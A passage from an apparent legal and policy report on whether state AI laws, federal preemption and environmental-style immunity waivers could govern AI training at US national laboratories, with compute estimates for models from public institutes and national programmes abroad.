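Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. If the state sued the company, the company might first be able to move the case to federal court, under a federal statute that allows this for contractors who act under federal officials and have a plausible federal defence. In November 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). OpenAI could hardly claim federal immunity for models that it builds for its own business and sells to the public.

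### Berkeley

The contractor at Berkeley, the Regents of the University of California, is a state body. The Regents could therefore argue that "person" in SB 53 does not include public bodies, a defence unavailable to the company that runs Livermore. The presumption from the school-district case would help them. California would reply that New York's law exempts universities and SB 53 does not, but SB 53 passed first, so the omission may mean very little. The state constitution also gives the university considerable independence from the legislature, although general public-safety laws can still apply to it.

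The Regents are a state body, but they run Doudna, the Energy Department's machine, under a federal contract, as a private company would, so the federal interest remains. A state licence or cap that blocked the department's own project would face the same objection under *GEO Group*. A state reporting requirement is easier to defend at Berkeley than at Livermore because Berkeley does open, unclassified science. A state official could read a report about a Berkeley model without a clearance, and the contract is less likely to forbid the report.

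State law could apply differently to Doudna's thousands of outside users. If a team from Stanford, a private university, trained a large enough model on the machine for its own research, Stanford would be the developer. California would have a much stronger case for requiring a report from Stanford, because the university would be using a federal facility, not running one. The legality of a cap would be harder to judge, because it would limit what the department could let outside users do with its computer.

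The university's Regents can refuse to bid for the next contract to run a federal laboratory if the department plans training they object to, a power over federal training that California lacks. The department would then have to find another contractor. Immunity does not prevent this, because refusing to bid is a business decision, not a regulation.

### Brookhaven

Brookhaven Science Associates, a limited liability company, runs Brookhaven for the Energy Department. The RAISE Act's definition of "person" includes limited liability companies, so the company would be a developer from January 2027 if it trained a large enough model. One of its owners acts on behalf of Stony Brook University, but the academic exemption covers accredited colleges and universities, and the company is neither.

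Brookhaven has no machine on the scale of El Capitan, so its scientists would more likely train a large model remotely, perhaps on Lux in Tennessee. The RAISE Act would still apply, because it covers any model developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part" in New York. SB 53 has no such territorial limit, and Morrison Foerster thinks it may apply to developers outside California.

The New York law comes closer to a licence than California's. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. The law gives officials no express power to reject a complete statement, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid share. New York would describe this as registration with a fee, and would cite the New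 Mexico decision to show that a laboratory contractor can be required to pay a general charge. The company would cite the cases of the mail driver and the Arkansas builder. A court might well let New York collect the form and the money but not let it stop the work of a contractor that failed to file. A true licence requirement or a compute cap would fare no better in New York than in California.

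The Ninth Circuit's decisions do not bind the federal courts in New York, which would have to rely on the Supreme Court's cases. Those cases are enough to defeat a licence requirement, but the outcome for a cap would be less certain because the Supreme Court has not decided a case like *GEO Group*.

The table gives the likely result of applying a general state law to work that the Energy Department has ordered.

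| Rule | Livermore | Berkeley | Brookhaven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Doubtful for weapons work, possible for unclassified facts | Probably survives | Probably survives, unless New York's exemptions make it discriminatory |
| Licence | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Compute cap | Very probably fails | Probably fails | Probably fails |

Some of these results could change if a state has ceded exclusive jurisdiction over a laboratory's site to the federal government, because state laws passed afterwards usually do not apply there without permission from Congress. This rule would not cover Berkeley Lab, which stands on university land. At the other two laboratories, lawyers would have to check the title to each parcel.

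A state would also struggle to verify the reports it did receive. California Globe describes an existing California rule for state research contracts that bars state agencies from auditing the records of Energy Department research centres but lets them rely on federal auditors.

### Preemption of state AI laws

Preemption is a separate reason a state law may not apply: a valid federal law displaces it, either because Congress says so or because the two conflict. Immunity comes from the Constitution and protects federal operations even if Congress has never legislated on the subject. Preemption can also free private companies from a state law, so if Congress preempted SB 53, OpenAI would benefit as much as Livermore.

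Even without an AI statute, federal law already preempts some state requirements. The Atomic Energy Act restricts the sharing of nuclear weapons data, so California could not require Livermore to include such data in a report, even if federal immunity did not apply.

As of late November 2026, the Trump administration had tried to override state AI laws mainly through documents that are not statutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant programme. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July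 the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency, sought comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly preempt laws such as Colorado's AI Act where they conflict.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can preempt state law in this way. It is right about the executive order, which can direct government lawyers to sue but cannot repeal a state statute. An agency can preempt state law if Congress has given it the authority, but the group disputes that Congress has given the commission that authority. No court had settled the matter. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's law, but the state replaced it with a milder one in May before any judge ruled.

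Several bills in Congress would give preemption a firmer basis, though none had passed. The House draft of June 2026 would suspend state laws for three years, Roll Call reported. The narrower FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal mostly with risk transparency and incident reporting, although California might argue that the word "new" spares a law already in force. Trahan's revised version would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal one. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. They had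 published no text at that point. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes a broad override less likely.

Trahan's version would leave California free to require more of OpenAI than Congress does, but it would probably not give the state any more power over Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. A clause that saves state laws from preemption does not change the federal government's immunity from state regulation, and courts let a state regulate a federal facility only when Congress has clearly consented.

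## Environmental waivers of immunity as a model for AI rules

Sovereign immunity is the rule that nobody can sue or penalise a government without its consent. Congress consents by passing a statute called a waiver, and its most thorough waivers are in pollution law. Many of the worst federal polluters were Energy Department weapons plants, so the history of these waivers is a fairly close guide to how a similar clause might work for AI training at a national laboratory.

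### From cooperation to permits

Before 1970, federal facilities were expected under the Clean Air Act only to cooperate with pollution officials, as far as was practicable and within their budgets. A Senate committee concluded that agencies had been "notoriously laggard". Congress then required them to comply with federal, state and local "requirements" on air pollution to the same extent as any person.

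Kentucky took this to include its permit system. In 1972 its officials asked the Army, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA, a federal power company) and the Atomic Energy Commission to apply for permits. The commission's site was a uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, which Union Carbide ran under contract. All three denied needing permits, though they sent or offered the information required by the application form. Kentucky sued and lost. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court held that federal sites had to meet the state's emission limits but could operate without its permits.

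The Court found no "clear and unambiguous" consent from Congress to the state permits. Permits give a state more power than emission limits do, because a plant without a permit had to shut down even if it met every emission standard. A state that could refuse permits could in effect close an Army base, and the justices did not believe that Congress had granted that power with the single word "requirements".

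A year earlier, ACUS (1975), a federal body that advises on administrative procedure, had proposed giving one federal agency exclusive authority to make federal sites comply. Congress mostly consented to state regulation instead. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main hazardous waste law, passed four months after *Hancock* and expressly covered "any requirement for permits or reporting". In 1977 Congress added similar wording to the air and water laws.

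The Energy Department then argued that the Atomic Energy Act entirely exempted its weapons plants from the hazardous waste law. A federal court in Tennessee rejected that argument in 1984, in a case about the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge. If an AI statute waived immunity but left in place an older law that the laboratories could rely on, they could make a similar claim.

### Fines for past violations

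Ohio sued the Energy Department in 1986 over pollution from its uranium plant at Fernald. The two sides settled almost everything except whether the department owed penalties for past violations. The amount at stake was $250,000, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992). The department accepted that it needed permits and that a court could impose "coercive" fines, which accumulate until an agency obeys an order, but denied that it could owe "punitive" fines for past violations.

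The Supreme Court agreed with the department in *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992). The hazardous waste waiver mentioned permits, reports and injunctions, all of which concern present or future conduct, and courts resolve any doubt about a waiver in the government's favour. Ohio warned that agencies would not comply without the threat of punishment. Justice David Souter conceded that an agency might sometimes break the law without that threat, but pointed out that coercive fines could become just as expensive once they started.

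Coercive fines would be a weak way to enforce a compute cap, because a laboratory could finish a forbidden training run before a court ordered it to stop, and it would owe nothing.

Congress reversed the decision for hazardous waste less than six months later, in the Federal Facility Compliance Act of October 1992. It did not make the same change to the other pollution laws, so the federal government's liability still depends on which law it has broken.

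| | Hazardous waste law | Clean Air Act | Clean Water Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| State permits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fines to enforce a court order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State fines for past violations | Yes, since 1992 | Appeals courts disagree | No |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | Yes | No |

### The hazardous waste waiver in detail

The waiver is in the U.S. Code title *The Public Health and Welfare*. It covers every department, agency and "instrumentality" in all three branches of government that controls a waste site or does anything that produces waste. It does not need to mention contractors because the law already covers them as "persons".

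Federal agencies must follow all federal, state and local rules on waste "in the same manner, and to the same extent, as any person". The waiver expressly covers the things that agencies had previously disputed, including permits, reports, injunctions, administrative orders, and fines "regardless of whether such penalties or fines are punitive or coercive". Agencies must also pay reasonable fees for permits and inspections. States generally have to spend the fines they collect on environmental work, which makes it harder to use a federal site as a source of general revenue.

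Federal employees do not personally owe civil penalties for their official acts, but they can face criminal charges and prison, even though their agency cannot be prosecuted. In 1989, for example, a jury convicted three civilian managers at the Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland of mishandling hazardous waste.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can issue orders to other agencies as it would to a company. Its order becomes final only after the other agency has had a chance to confer with EPA's head.

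The president may exempt a site from any of these requirements after finding the exemption to be "in the paramount interest of the United States". An exemption lasts up to a year, and the president can renew it. A shortage of money is a valid reason only if the president asked Congress for it and Congress refused. The president originally had to report each January on the exemptions from the previous year, but Congress ended that duty in 2000.

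The Energy Department also obtained a concession on mixed waste, which is both chemically hazardous and radioactive. It owes no fines for storing this waste in breach of the usual rules as long as it follows an approved treatment plan. Even the broadest waiver therefore made an exception for a problem the weapons complex couldn't solve quickly.

### Groom Lake and other exemptions

Groom Lake, an Air Force site in Nevada, is better known as Area 51. In the 1990s, former workers and a worker's widow sued the Air Force, claiming it had poisoned them by burning hazardous waste in the open, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *High court won't review "state secrets" privilege in 'Area 51' case* (1998). They also sued the EPA for failing to inspect the site.

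The Air Force withheld almost all evidence. Its secretary, Sheila Widnall, invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep military secrets from a court. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the claim against the Air Force in *Kasza v. Browner* (1998) because the claim's whole subject was secret. It also held that the president's power to grant exemptions did not replace the privilege. The government can therefore defeat a lawsuit about a secret site even if the president has not exempted the site.

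The claim against EPA achieved more. After the workers sued, EPA spent three months inspecting the site and gave its report to Nevada officials who had the right clearances. The trial judge ruled that the law required EPA to publish the report unless the president granted an exemption. In September 1995 President Clinton exempted the site only from rules that would require disclosing classified information to unauthorised people, so the Air Force still had to handle its waste lawfully and admit inspectors. The Ninth Circuit upheld the exemption. President George W. Bush was still renewing it in 2003, according to a White House memorandum.

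EPA had argued that publishing the report would be a crime under the espionage laws. The Ninth Circuit did not resolve the question, because the exemption had made it moot. A contractor required to report a classified AI run would face a similar dilemma.

Other presidents have granted much broader exemptions. In 1980 President Carter exempted Fort Allen in Puerto Rico from the hazardous waste law and several others so it could house refugees. The most recent example, *Presidential Determination Concerning the Air Force's Jet Fighter Training Operations* (Trump, 2026), exempts training flights in three western states from most of the Clean Water Act for a year. Trump issued it while an environmental group was suing over those operations. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Issues Presidential Determination* (2026) describes it as removing obstacles to critical military training. Pollution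 law does not define "paramount interest", and the judges in the Groom Lake case let the president decide what qualifies.

### One agency against another

The same team of Justice Department lawyers defended the Air Force and EPA in the Groom Lake cases. The workers objected that a regulator should not share lawyers with the site it regulates, but the Ninth Circuit saw no reason to disqualify the lawyers. This is normal because the attorney general represents most of the executive branch. For a related reason, one agency can rarely sue another. Federal courts decide disputes between genuine opponents, and two departments whose heads answer to the same president may not qualify.

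An agency can sometimes fine another without going to court. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Administrative Assessment of Civil Penalties Against Federal Agencies* (1997) that EPA may do this under the Clean Air Act, despite objections from the Defense Department. In 2000 the office reached the same conclusion about underground storage tanks. Collecting the money is harder. When the Air Force questioned a fine from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the office's *Constitutionality of Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1989) concluded that the executive branch should settle any dispute over payment internally, because only the attorney general could enforce the fine.

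TVA tested these limits when EPA accused it of rebuilding parts of nine coal-fired power plants without permits. EPA ordered expensive changes, which TVA refused to make. EPA believed it could not sue another federal body, so it had its own appeals board reconsider the order, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Whitman*. In 2003 the court held that TVA could ignore the order because the Constitution did not allow EPA to attach heavy penalties to it before proving a violation in court. EPA would therefore have to sue TVA to prove its case.

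States and private citizens do not have this problem because they are outside the executive branch. An agency can also agree in advance to deadlines, penalties and a dispute procedure, so that the regulator has agreed terms to enforce and does not have to start over each time.

### Hanford's deadlines

The best-known agreement of this kind, which the Energy Department, EPA and Washington State signed in 1989, covers the clean-up at Hanford. *Tri-Party Agreement Overview* (Brasher and Turner, 2024) lists the penalties for missing a deadline as $5,000 for the first week and $10,000 for each week after that, so a full year's delay would cost $515,000. That is less than a hundredth of one percent of the $6.15 billion the state estimated Hanford needed in 2026 to stay on schedule (Washington State Department of Ecology, *Cleanup Catchup*, 2025).

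If the Energy Department disagrees with the state, project managers have 30 days to settle the matter and senior managers another 21. The head of the state's ecology department then has 14 days to decide, and the Energy Department can appeal to a state board or the state courts. A dispute with EPA can take 107 days, and EPA's head, rather than a judge, makes the final decision. Both regulators can also take action against Hanford's contractors, which avoids the difficulty of suing a federal agency.

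The department has met most of its deadlines on paper, but its sites usually renegotiated a deadline when they were about to miss it, according to the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *DOE Should Take Actions to Improve Oversight of Cleanup Milestones* (2019). A postponed milestone doesn't count as missed and brings no fine, and the sites did not keep a record of the original dates. Hanford officials told GAO, which audits the executive branch for Congress, that they had completed more than 1,300 milestones since 1989 and missed only 62. Officials at Savannah River, a weapons site in South Carolina, couldn't recall missing any. GAO found at least 14 milestones that the department had moved, some by as much as six years, without telling Congress that they were late.

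The main delay at Hanford shows that a deadline can slip by more than a decade. The original schedule called for a plant to treat the site's tank waste by 2011. When the department fell behind, Washington State sued in 2008 and obtained a consent decree, a settlement that a judge enforces. By 2022 the parties had amended the decree four times. In September 2025 the state was still overseeing tests at the first part of the plant, which had not yet received any real waste.

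Much of this is due to a lack of money. The deadlines are enforceable only if Congress provides the funds. GAO found that the department's budget requests for 2016 to 2018 were at least $1.5 billion a year below what a senior official thought it needed to meet its agreements. The EPA's *R10 Hanford Transition Paper* (2025) warned that without a larger budget the department would miss or try to renegotiate more deadlines.

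The agreement has been more useful for getting information. In January 2020 the state fined the department more than $1 million for withholding data about the site (Northwest Public Broadcasting, *Washington State Regulators Fine Feds More Than $1 Million Over Hanford*, 2020). John Price, a state official, said inspectors needed the records because they sometimes found problems the department had missed (Bush, *Washington state fines feds*, 2020). The two sides later settled, and the state said it would get the access it needed.

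Without the waivers and the agreement, Washington State would have had little power to obtain the data or a court-enforced schedule. The record suggests that outside regulation can open a federal programme to scrutiny and improve its conduct, but cannot reliably make it meet deadlines.

### Nuclear safety without an outside regulator

Washington State can regulate the chemicals in Hanford's mixed waste but not the radioactive material, because the Atomic Energy Act leaves that to the Energy Department. At most of its laboratories and weapons plants, the department is the owner and customer as well as the regulator. It sets the nuclear safety rules, inspects the sites and fines the contractors that run them.

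Congress added some outside scrutiny in 1988 by creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Its experts can enter weapons sites, read classified records and publish recommendations, but they cannot issue fines or close a building. The energy secretary may reject a recommendation but has to explain why in public.

In the 1990s the department came close to giving up its regulatory role. In 1995 an advisory committee set up by Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary recommended that outside agencies take over nearly all safety regulation at the department's nuclear sites. O'Leary endorsed a gradual transfer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial reactors. From 1997 the department and the commission tested the idea at Berkeley Lab and at one facility each at Oak Ridge and Savannah River. Commission staff inspected the sites as if they held licences, and the two agencies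 considered whether the licence should go to the department or its contractor. The same question is open for AI training.

The commission and the department drew opposite conclusions from the trials. The commission thought it could regulate such facilities without many changes or much expense, while the department doubted that the benefits justified the costs. Bill Richardson, the second secretary after O'Leary, abandoned the plan in 1999. In 1997, however, the commission had taken over safety oversight of the Paducah plant, the one in *Hancock*, after Congress moved the plant's operation to a separate enrichment company.

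In May 2025 Trump extended the department's self-regulation by ordering it to speed up its approval of test reactors, including some that private companies would build outside the national laboratories.

Self-regulation of AI would have the same strengths and conflict of interest as the Energy Department testing in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The safety board is a useful middle option, but a board without the power to stop a training run could not enforce a cap.

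### How training differs from waste

Pollution is a by-product of an agency's work, so the agency can usually meet a pollution limit with better filters or storage and rarely has to give up its mission. A compute cap restricts the work itself. If a weapons laboratory wants a model that takes 3×10²⁶ operations to train and the cap is 10²⁶, it can't train that model under the cap. The president would probably receive more requests for exemptions than under pollution laws, each for a project that some department considers important.

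Waste also stays where it is for decades, and neighbours can find it in their wells, which gives states evidence and a strong motive to act. AI training leaves records and a large electricity bill, but the finished model fits on a few storage drives and harms nobody nearby until someone uses it or it escapes.

An AI regulator would also have much less time to act. In the 107 days that a dispute with EPA can take, El Capitan could perform about 1.6×10²⁶ operations at 40 percent utilisation. A regulator that had to wait for the process to end would often rule after the model was finished. Fining the agency then would not undo the training, and moving the limit whenever a laboratory approached it, as has happened with deadlines at Hanford, would make the cap ineffective.

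Shortage of money has the opposite effect. It delays a clean-up and so causes violations, but it makes a forbidden training run less likely.

### A draft clause

The following clause is illustrative and does not come from any bill. It adapts the hazardous waste waiver to a federal law that already contains a cap, licences, reporting duties and an office cleared to handle classified reports.

> **(a)** Each federal department, agency and instrumentality that trains an AI model or pays for its training, or that owns or controls a computing cluster, shall obey every federal requirement on training compute, including caps, licences, reports and inspections, to the same extent as a private person. The United States waives its immunity from these requirements and from any order or civil penalty that enforces them, whether punitive or coercive. **(b)** A contractor that trains a model for an agency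 has the same duties. No agency, contract or secrecy rule may prevent a report to the cleared office. **(c)** Before a run passes a threshold, the President may exempt it from a cap or licence on finding that this is in the paramount interest of the United States. The exemption shall state the maximum number of operations and shall last no more than one year. It shall not remove the duty to report. **(d)** An order to stop a run takes effect at once. Only the President may set it aside, in writing. Within seven days of each exemption or decision to set aside an order, the President shall send it, with reasons, to the congressional intelligence and armed services committees, and shall publish any unclassified part.

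Part (a) names both punitive and coercive penalties because of the Fernald case. It covers only federal requirements, so it would not give California or New York any new power over a laboratory. Because the Commerce Department probably can't sue the Energy Department, part (d) requires the president to decide their dispute openly instead of letting it drag on between officials.

### Testing the clause on three runs

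If the contractor at Argonne used Solstice to train an open science model with 2×10²⁶ operations, the run would take about 23 days at 40 percent utilisation. The contractor and the Energy Department would both need to comply, so neither could avoid the licence by calling the other the developer. If they started without one, Commerce could stop the run immediately and impose a penalty. The president could still grant an exemption, and Trump's decision on training flights suggests the standard is not hard to meet. But the work is unclassified, so the reasons would be public, and other scientists could judge whether a chemistry model was a paramount national interest.

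At Livermore, a classified run of 3×10²⁶ operations on El Capitan would take more than six months. The contractor would report the run to the cleared office, and the NNSA could not forbid this. If the cap were 10²⁶ operations, the president would have to approve the run and set a maximum number of operations for it. An exemption limited only to one year, as in pollution law, would allow far too much computation on a fast machine. Solstice could perform about 3×10²⁷ operations in a year, thirty times the cap.

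An intelligence agency that trained a model on rented chips in a classified cloud region would be the hardest case. The clause would at least close the gap in a developer-based rule, because part (a) names agencies directly. The cleared office could compare the agency's report with the cloud provider's bills. But if the agency filed nothing, the office might not know which bills to ask for. A cluster-based reporting duty on the provider would help if it also covered how much each customer used.

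An outsider who sued over such a run would probably lose because of the state secrets privilege, as the Groom Lake workers did. Those workers knew about the smoke and could claim that it had made them ill. An analyst who learned of an unreported training run would have no similar injury to sue over and would have to go to an inspector general or Congress. The draft does not protect that analyst from retaliation. It would need to do so explicitly, since the Office of Legal Counsel's *Waiver of Sovereign Immunity with Respect to Whistleblower Provisions of Environmental Statutes* (2005) found that Congress had waived immunity from the whistleblower rules in the hazardous waste and clean air laws but not in the Clean Water Act.

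## Models trained by public institutes and national AI programmes

Switzerland's largest language model comes from two federal universities. A university and a government research institute in Abu Dhabi have also trained models, as have public laboratories in Spain, Japan and China. India and South Korea instead give public money or chips to private firms. Many of these models took far more compute than any model a US national laboratory is known to have finished. Most of them took more than the 10²⁴ operations that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow, but none in this section reached the 10²⁵ at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk.

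### Apertus

Researchers at ETH Zurich and EPFL, federal public institutions with their own legal personality, released Apertus in September 2025. They trained it on Alps, a machine at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which is part of ETH Zurich. EPFL's *Apertus* lists the backers as CSCS, which gave more than 10 million GPU hours; the board that governs the federal institutes; and Swisscom, a majority state-owned telecoms company.

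The first version of the larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 6.3×10²⁴ operations. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) calculate a total about 7 percent higher, 6.74×10²⁴, using a detailed account of the model's architecture.

Apertus's main training run took about 6 million GPU hours on chips with a 16-bit peak of roughly 0.99 petaflops each. The published compute total therefore implies a utilisation of 32 percent, the same as Oak Ridge measured in its largest test on Frontier. An inspector who knew only the GPU hours and assumed 50 percent utilisation, as the European Commission did in one of its examples, would calculate 1.07×10²⁵ operations and wrongly place Apertus above the EU threshold.

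Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that repeating the run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, including interruptions. Under the draft treaty, the developers would need approval for such a run because it would pass 10²² operations in a little over three hours. It would reach 10²⁴ operations, where the ban begins, after about 13 days, with less than a sixth of the training data used. Yet Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS (2026) that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

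Apertus 1.5, which the institutions released on 24 July 2026, continues the training of the first version. According to Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the developers trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion more tokens and the 8-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion more. By the published method, the larger model's total training compute is now about 7.6×10²⁴ operations, and it could train on some 5 trillion more tokens before reaching 10²⁵. The team plans regular updates, and the third from now would exceed that threshold if each added another 2 trillion tokens.

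The treaty has a tighter limit for further training, allowing 10²³ operations for a run on an existing model. Training on the 2 trillion new tokens took about 9×10²³ operations, nine times that limit. Even the small model's update, at 1.9×10²³, would be illegal, although its original training, at 7×10²³, would only have needed approval.

Alps would also be a hard case for any definition of a cluster. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) explains that CSCS uses software labels to divide the machine into platforms for AI, weather forecasting and other sciences. Staff can move nodes between platforms by changing the labels, and they temporarily enlarged the AI platform to meet the Apertus release deadline. The AI platform had about 6,000 of the machine's 10,752 Grace Hopper chips. A regulator who measured only that platform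 would underestimate CSCS's training capacity by almost half.

### Abu Dhabi's university and its research institute

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, founded by the Abu Dhabi government, published six open models in November 2026. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the university's technical report, gives enough detail to estimate the training compute for each. The flagship has 375 billion parameters but uses only 23.6 billion of them for each token. Pretraining and the stage after it covered about 17 trillion tokens, which gives 2.4×10²⁴ operations. A smaller model uses all of its 32 billion parameters for every token and was trained on nearly 24 trillion tokens, which gives 4.6×10²⁴ operations, almost twice as many as the flagship.

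The 7-billion-parameter model, which the university designed for consumer hardware, is very close to the treaty's threshold for banned training. Its pretraining took about 9.1×10²³ operations if the developer excludes the layer that converts the model's internal numbers into words, or 1.05×10²⁴ if the developer includes it, and either count is reasonable.

The flagship model scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on one test of tool use, but it was weaker at expert-level science. The university trained all six models on Nvidia H200 nodes that also ran other work.

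The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which makes the Falcon models, is closer to the government. It describes itself as the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council (Technology Innovation Institute, 2026). According to ASPIRE, another part of the same organisation, Law No. 14 of 2020 created the council. The law, as published in the Abu Dhabi Government gazette, gives the council "independent corporate personality" but attaches it to the Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet.

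The institute's largest documented training run is still the one described in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023). TII trained a model with 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens, using about 3.8×10²⁴ operations and up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s in Amazon's cloud. Amazon still advertises Falcon as a product of its infrastructure. A rule that regulated clusters would therefore have applied to Amazon, an American company, regardless of its customer's legal status.

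TII has since turned to smaller models. The largest model described in *Falcon-H1* (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, 2025) has 34 billion parameters. The institute's 2026 releases include a vision model with 600 million parameters and a dialect model, which *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) introduced in October.

### Other national programmes

The table adds programmes in Spain, China, Japan, India and South Korea, using the developers' published parameter and token counts. Except for Apertus, the estimates assume six operations per active parameter per token and leave out later fine-tuning. A dash marks a detail that is unclear or unpublished.

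| Model | Developer and legal form | Public funder | Machine | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | ETH Zurich and EPFL, federal universities | Swiss government | Alps | 70 | 17 | 7.6×10²⁴ |
| K2-Horizon 32B (2026) | Mohamed bin Zayed University | Abu Dhabi government | Shared H200 cluster | 32 | 23.8 | 4.6×10²⁴ |
| K2-Horizon 375B (2026) | Mohamed bin Zayed University | Abu Dhabi government | Shared H200 cluster | 23.6 active | 17 | 2.4×10²⁴ |
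| Falcon-H1 34B (2025) | TII, government institute | Abu Dhabi government | – | 34 | 18 | 3.7×10²⁴ |
| ALIA-40B (2025) | Barcelona Supercomputing Center, public consortium | Spanish government | MareNostrum 5 | 40 | 9 | 2.2×10²⁴ |
| Emu3.5 (2025) | Beijing Academy of AI, non-profit institute | Science ministry and Beijing city | – | 34 | 10 | 2×10²⁴ |
| Intern-S1 (2025) | Shanghai AI Laboratory, state-backed institute | Shanghai city | – | 28 active | 5 added | 8×10²³ added |
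| PanGu-α (2021) | Peng Cheng Laboratory, government laboratory, with Huawei | Guangdong and Shenzhen | Cloud Brain II | 200 | 0.04 | 5×10²² |
| TeleChat2-115B (2024) | China Telecom, state-owned company | – | Chinese-made chips | 115 | 10 | 6.9×10²⁴ |
| LLM-jp-3 172B (2024) | National Institute of Informatics, public institute | Japanese government | Mainly rented cloud | 172 | 2.1 | 2.2×10²⁴ |
| Fugaku-LLM (2024) | Universities, the RIKEN institute and companies | Japanese government | Fugaku | 13 | 0.38 | 3×10²² |
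| Sarvam 105B (2026) | Sarvam AI, private firm | IndiaAI Mission | Subsidised H100s | 10 active | 12 | 7×10²³ |
| A.X K1 (2026) | SK Telecom, private firm | Science ministry | – | 33 active | 10 | 2×10²⁴ |
| Solar Open (2025) | Upstage, private firm | Science ministry | Chips rented by the state | 12 active | 20 | 1.4×10²⁴ |

Ten of the fourteen models were trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. A cap at that level would stop both the leading companies and most countries' attempts to train a model of their own.

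The Shanghai laboratory's total depends heavily on whether it includes the training of the model it started from. Intern-S1 began as a model from Alibaba, a private company, and the laboratory trained it further on scientific material. Including the original training raises the total from 8×10²³ to about 5.6×10²⁴. In February 2026 the laboratory released a successor, Intern-S1-Pro, with around a trillion parameters, 22 billion of them active. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy on a list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology, which limits the academy's access to chips.

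Researchers in Japan trained Fugaku-LLM on 13,824 nodes of RIKEN's Fugaku, a supercomputer with no GPUs, using only 3×10²² operations. The national research institute AIST runs a machine better suited to training models, ABCI 3.0, which has more than 6,000 H200 GPUs. The economy ministry also pays for companies' computing through its GENIAC programme, which supported a 100-billion-parameter model from Preferred Networks.

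The Indian government lets firms and universities rent chips below the market price. In 2025 it chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a national model and allotted the company 4,096 H100s. It also funds BharatGen, a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. South Korea's science ministry runs a contest between companies, which must train their models from scratch.

The European Union has the hardware for much larger runs. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) counts 24,000 GPUs in Jupiter, a machine in Germany that belongs to EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body. At 40 percent utilisation, the whole machine could perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over a day and 10²⁵ in 12 days. A French machine, Alice Recoque, was due in 2026. Abecassis and colleagues also expected five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips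 each by 2027, and in November 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said seven were planned. Even with H100s, which are already old, a site of that size could complete 10²⁶ operations in about a month.

Europe's public models have so far used little of this capacity, because many research groups share it. Abecassis and colleagues estimated that the G7 countries other than the United States had total computing power equivalent to 79,000 H100s in October 2025, against 1,079,000 for the United States. They projected that a leading training run would cost $6.6 billion by 2028, and argue that middle-sized countries should pool their machines and researchers.

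### Public bodies under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's definition of a provider avoids the difficulty that "person" causes in American statutes. An individual, a legal entity such as a company, a government authority or agency, or any "other body" can be a provider if it builds a general-purpose model, or commissions one, and puts the model on the market under its own name. A developer is still a provider if it is publicly owned or offers its model as a free download. Providers outside the Union have the same duties if they place their models on the Union market, so the act can cover institutes in Zurich and Abu Dhabi.

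*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that all providers of general-purpose models have transparency and copyright duties, but only those whose models pose systemic risk have substantial duties to manage it. These providers must test their models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) quotes a recital under which compute used for fine-tuning also counts towards the cumulative 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, because compute is only one of the criteria in the act's annex.

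The EU AI Act imposes only a weak form of licensing. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will meet the compute threshold, but doesn't need permission to train or release the model. The Commission can later require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

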